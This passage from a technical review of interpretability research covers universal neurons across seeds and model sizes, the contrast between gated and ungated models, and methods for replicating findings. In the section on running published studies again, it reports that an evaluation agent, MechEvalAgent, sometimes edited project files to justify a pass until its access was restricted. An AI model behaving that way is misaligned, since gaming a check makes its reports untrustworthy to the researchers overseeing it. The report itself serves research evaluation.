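Another limitation is that Trott studied attention heads, not neurons. GPT-2 Small has 144 heads and 36,864 neurons. Attending to the previous token is simple and useful to almost any language model, while most neurons have much narrower roles and may well be less consistent across models. Trott also measured only where the heads attend, not whether the models' predictions depend on them.

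### Universal neurons

For neurons, the main evidence comes from Gurnee and colleagues, who compared five copies of GPT-2 Small and five of GPT-2 Medium that differed only in their random seed. They ran each model on the same 100 million tokens and correlated the activations of every neuron in one copy with those of every neuron in the other four. For each neuron $i$, they took the best match $j$ in each other copy $m$ and subtracted a baseline:

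$$\varrho_i = \frac{1}{4}\sum_{m}\left(\max_j \rho_{i,j}^{m} - \max_j \bar\rho_{i,j}^{m}\right)$$

Here $\rho$ is the correlation with a real neuron, and $\bar\rho$ is the correlation with a direction made by mixing the neurons of each layer with a random matrix. The mixing keeps nearly all the layer's information but removes the special status of single neurons. The difference measures how much better a neuron matches other neurons than arbitrary directions. If its best matches average 0.85 and the baseline averages 0.30, the excess is 0.55.

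Gurnee and colleagues called a neuron universal if the excess was above 0.5. In GPT-2 Medium, 1,253 of 98,304 neurons (1.3%) met this threshold, compared with 4.2% in GPT-2 Small and 1.3% in Pythia 160M.

The universal neurons were also active less often than other neurons in their layer, had larger weights, and usually had a clear interpretation. Many responded to one word or part of a word, and 18 of the 26 English letters had a neuron that responded to them. Others tracked the previous token, the position in the text, grammatical features such as plurals, or topics such as places in Japan. Their best matches were usually at a similar depth in the other model. A neuron that looks clear in a case study is therefore more likely than average to have a counterpart in a model trained from another seed, though most neurons have none.

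The figure of 1 to 5% depends on the threshold, for which Gurnee and colleagues say there is no principled value. It also counts only one-to-one matches. Suppose one model has a neuron for French and another for legal text, while a second model has one neuron for their sum and one for their difference. Both pairs carry the same information, but if the two properties are independent and vary equally, no neuron in one pair has a correlation above 0.71 with a neuron in the other, and random mixtures of neurons can correlate as strongly. So a neuron without a counterpart may have a role that several neurons share in the other model. *From Plato to Aristotle* (2026) reports a similar pattern in SAEs, where features that rarely match one to one across seeds lie in small groups of directions that recur.

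It is also unclear whether larger models have fewer universal neurons. GPT-2 Medium has a smaller share than GPT-2 Small, but so does Pythia 160M, which is close to GPT-2 Small in size. *From Plato to Aristotle* points out that the baseline could also produce such a drop. The baseline is a maximum over many random mixtures, and if it grows faster with model size than the real matches do, the excess over the baseline shrinks even when neurons are just as consistent. Using the same baseline for every model size would show whether this explains the drop.

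In gated models, researchers would have to look for the largest correlation in absolute value, since a counterpart may have the opposite sign.

### When universal neurons emerge

Nandan, Chou and colleagues (2025) followed the five copies of GPT-2 Small through training in *Universal Neurons in GPT-2*. They used 5 million tokens and three checkpoints, at 25%, 50% and 75% of training. The table shows the percentage of neurons that counted as universal at three thresholds:

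| Training steps | Excess correlation above 0.4 | Above 0.5 | Above 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 9.58 | 4.74 | 2.00 |
| 200,000 | 10.99 | 5.56 | 2.35 |
| 300,000 | 11.33 | 5.71 | 2.41 |

Raising or lowering the threshold by 0.1 changes the share by a factor of about two, which is far more than it changes over 200,000 steps of training. The figures can't be compared directly with the earlier 4.2%, because Nandan and colleagues compared two copies at a time, while Gurnee and colleagues averaged over four comparisons. A neuron with a counterpart in only one other copy can pass Nandan and colleagues' test but fail Gurnee and colleagues'.

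At the 0.5 threshold, the share of universal neurons at the first checkpoint was already 83% of the share at the third. Most universal neurons therefore probably emerged in the first quarter of training, but the study can't show when in that quarter. The previous-token heads in Pythia emerged within the first 1% of training, so finding out would require checkpoints from that period.

Once a neuron was universal, it usually stayed universal. More than 80% of universal neurons still met the criterion at the next checkpoint, and in the last two layers more than 90% did. Universal neurons in the middle layers were less stable.

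Nandan and colleagues also tested neurons by setting them to zero. Removing universal neurons this way changed the model's predictions substantially, by far the most in the first layer, while removing other neurons had little effect. The researchers conclude that universal neurons are central to how the model works.

The comparison needs checking before it can support this conclusion. The paper describes the second group as all non-universal neurons, which would be about 34,800 of 36,864. If so, GPT-2 Small works almost as well without 94% of its MLP neurons, which is a much more surprising result than the one the paper emphasises. If the group was in fact a smaller sample, the comparison depends on how the researchers chose it. Universal neurons also tend to have large weights, so setting one to zero may remove more from the residual stream than setting a typical neuron to zero. Comparing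 them with neurons from the same layers that make equally large contributions to the residual stream would show whether universality itself matters.

### A contrast between gated and ungated models

Some findings seem to reverse between models. In their 2025 paper, Gerstner and Schütze note that neurons which remove what they detect appear mostly in late layers of the gated models they studied, whereas earlier work had found such neurons mainly in early layers of GPT-2 and OPT, which have no gates. They conclude that gated models have quite a different internal structure. But the studies used three different definitions:

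| What the researchers looked for | Models without gates | Gated models |
|---|---|---|
| Output weights that lower the scores of a small set of tokens (suppression neurons) | Last layers of GPT-2, Pythia and Phi | Mostly the last layers of OLMo-7B |
| Input and output weights that point in opposing directions (depletion neurons) | Mainly the first quarter of GPT-2 and Pythia 160M, among neurons that are active very often | Mainly late layers in 12 models |
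| Neurons that detect a token and write against it | First half of OPT | Not measured |

By the first definition, there is no contrast. Lad, Gurnee and Tegmark (2024) counted suppression neurons in 11 ungated models for *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs* and found the highest density in the final layers of every one. Gerstner and Schütze report much the same for OLMo-7B in their appendix. *A Mechanistic Analysis of Looped Reasoning Language Models* (2026) extends the count to models that run the same block of layers several times. In most of these, prediction and suppression neurons are mainly in the final layers, which run only once.

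The first two definitions also cover mostly different neurons. Of the 410 suppression neurons in OLMo-7B, only one belongs to either of the two depletion classes, though this count is approximate because it relies on a guess about the usual sign of each neuron's activation. Even so, a researcher who treated "suppression" and "depletion" as synonyms would be comparing two nearly separate groups.

The OPT result is based on the third definition. Voita and colleagues found that over 80% of OPT's token detectors lower the scores of the tokens that activate them. One detector for "weather" raises the scores of "patterns" and "conditions" and lowers that of "weather". Gerstner and Schütze acknowledge that these neurons may not meet the weight-based definition of depletion neurons, because Voita and colleagues identified them from activations.

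The second row still shows a contrast between gated and ungated models, even though the researchers compared input and output weights in both. But Gurnee and colleagues described the neurons that are active most often, while Gerstner and Schütze classified every neuron. The ungated models that Oh and colleagues trained provide better evidence for a real difference. In those models, 83.2% of all neurons write against the direction they read, whereas in the gated models, neurons that strengthen what they read dominate the early-middle layers.

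The cosine also doesn't mean quite the same thing in the two designs. An ungated neuron has one input vector, which passes through the nonlinearity and determines when the neuron is active. In a gated neuron, the gate vector has this role, but the sign of its cosine with the output vector is arbitrary. The comparison therefore uses the linear vector instead. A measure based on activations would avoid this problem. For a neuron with activation $a$ and residual stream $x$, the product

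$$a\,(w_{\text{out}}\cdot x)$$

is positive when the neuron strengthens a direction already present in the stream and negative when it weakens it. This works with or without gates, and reversing the signs of $w_{\text{in}}$ and $w_{\text{out}}$ leaves it unchanged.

Different definitions therefore explain part of the contrast, and a difference in how neurons' weights relate probably explains the rest. Gating is a plausible cause of that difference, but the two groups of models also differ in size, training data and other design choices. Even a small design choice can matter, as the placement of normalisation may have in the 350-million-parameter OPT model. To isolate the effect of gating, researchers would need to train pairs of models that differ only in gating.

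### Running published studies again

A finding can also fail in the original model. In *The Story is Not the Science*, Bai, Baumgartner and colleagues (2026) argue that reviewers should run a study's code instead of judging only its write-up. They built an AI agent, MechEvalAgent, that does this for interpretability research. It checks whether the conclusions follow from the results and whether the code runs and reproduces the reported numbers. It also tests whether the finding holds in a new model and on new data, and whether the method works on a related task.

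An evaluation of 30 projects included checks of reproducibility and coherence. AI agents had produced 20 of the projects, half as replications of known results and half as answers to open questions. The other ten were code repositories written by people. More than 90% of the projects failed at least one reproducibility check, and 80% failed at least one coherence check.

Some failures were serious. One AI-written report said its evidence strongly supported a circuit, although the circuit alone retained −4.2% of the model's performance. Another called a circuit important even though ablating it had only 0.73 times the effect of ablating random components. A third reported a correlation of 0.66 without disclosing that it came from the first 20 examples. The correlation on the full dataset was 0.72. Among the human-written projects, one lacked the code for two reported experiments, and another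 included a notebook that wouldn't open.

The 90% figure doesn't estimate how much published interpretability research is wrong, because two-thirds of the projects came from AI agents and many failures were missing packages or similar faults that don't affect the conclusion. Bai and colleagues also ran each evaluation three times and counted a check as failed if any run failed it.

Three of the paper's authors evaluated the same projects as MechEvalAgent, using the same checklists, with one person per project. They found 87 problems. MechEvalAgent found 67 of these and 51 others. Its agreement with the three authors was above 80% in each of the three areas, but fell to about 45% on average when it couldn't run the code. In early runs, the agent sometimes edited a project's files to justify a pass, so the researchers restricted its access.

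The human evaluators and the agent disagreed about when a finding holds in a new model. When the models differed in size, the agent sometimes checked only whether their early layers had the same general function, which the human evaluators considered too weak. For a single neuron, the equivalent would be reporting that another model also has neurons related to years in its late layers, without checking that any of them is active on the same texts or has the same effect as the original neuron. Researchers therefore need to specify which kind of correspondence they will test before they attempt a replication.

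### Four steps of replication

Researchers can test a finding about a neuron in steps, changing more at each one:

| What changes | What success supports |
|---|---|
| The texts | The description holds for this neuron on another kind of text |
| The random seed | The finding comes from the design and training data, not from one starting point |
| The size | It doesn't depend on one particular number of neurons or layers |
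| The model family | It holds across several designs and training datasets |

A neuron keeps its number only in the first step, where researchers can repeat the test on different texts and measure how much two sets of selected neurons overlap, as Cavus and colleagues did with hallucination neurons. Barez and colleagues propose a general version of this measure, which averages the similarity between the results of every pair of runs. It works between separately trained models only after researchers have matched their neurons.

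At the second step, the number of seeds matters. If a kind of neuron appears in all $n$ seeds tested, the share of seeds that lack it could, at 95% confidence, still be as high as

$$1-0.05^{1/n}$$

This is 78% for two seeds, 45% for five and 28% for nine. Finding a neuron in a second seed is therefore useful evidence that it isn't an accident, but it doesn't show that every training run produces one.

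A replication can also be partial. *Which State Should Prediction Read?* (2026), a study of layers and attention heads, sorts its effects into three groups: those that replicated in sign and approximate size in a second seed, those that replicated only in sign, and those that did not replicate. For example, removing one layer had an effect of 2.26 in one seed and 0.56 in the other. The paper uses such results only as evidence of an effect's direction. The same rule would suit neuron ablations, whose effects are often small and variable.

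The third step can fail within one family. Voita and colleagues found that OPT models with fewer than 6.7 billion parameters have many neurons that switch on and off at regular intervals through the text. In the 125-million-parameter model, ten of these neurons together cover every position. The larger models have none, though they still have neurons that respond to position less precisely. Whether the finding holds at larger sizes therefore depends on whether it is about positional neurons in general or this regular pattern. Larger models usually differ in both width and depth, so a failure to hold doesn't show which of the two matters.

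Matching neurons also takes much more computation as models grow. Comparing every neuron in one copy of GPT-2 Medium with every neuron in another requires about 9.7 billion correlations. Gurnee and colleagues suggest comparing only neurons in nearby layers, which needs less computation but would miss a counterpart in a distant layer.

Researchers who test a finding in a new model family also have to deal with different tokenizers. One model may treat "nowadays" as a single token while another splits it into three, so their activations can't be compared token by token. Researchers can instead record each neuron's activation at the end of every word. They can also match neurons by the words whose scores they raise, then test whether the matched neurons are active in the same places in a text.

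Sometimes only part of a finding holds in other models. Lad and colleagues found that prediction neurons become common from about the middle of the network in all three families they studied, but the density of these neurons in Phi was at least three times that in GPT-2 or Pythia. The choice of models also limits how far a finding can be generalized. Gerstner and Schütze's 12 models come from six families, but all of them are gated, so agreement among them supports a claim about gated models and provides little evidence about GPT-2, which is not gated.
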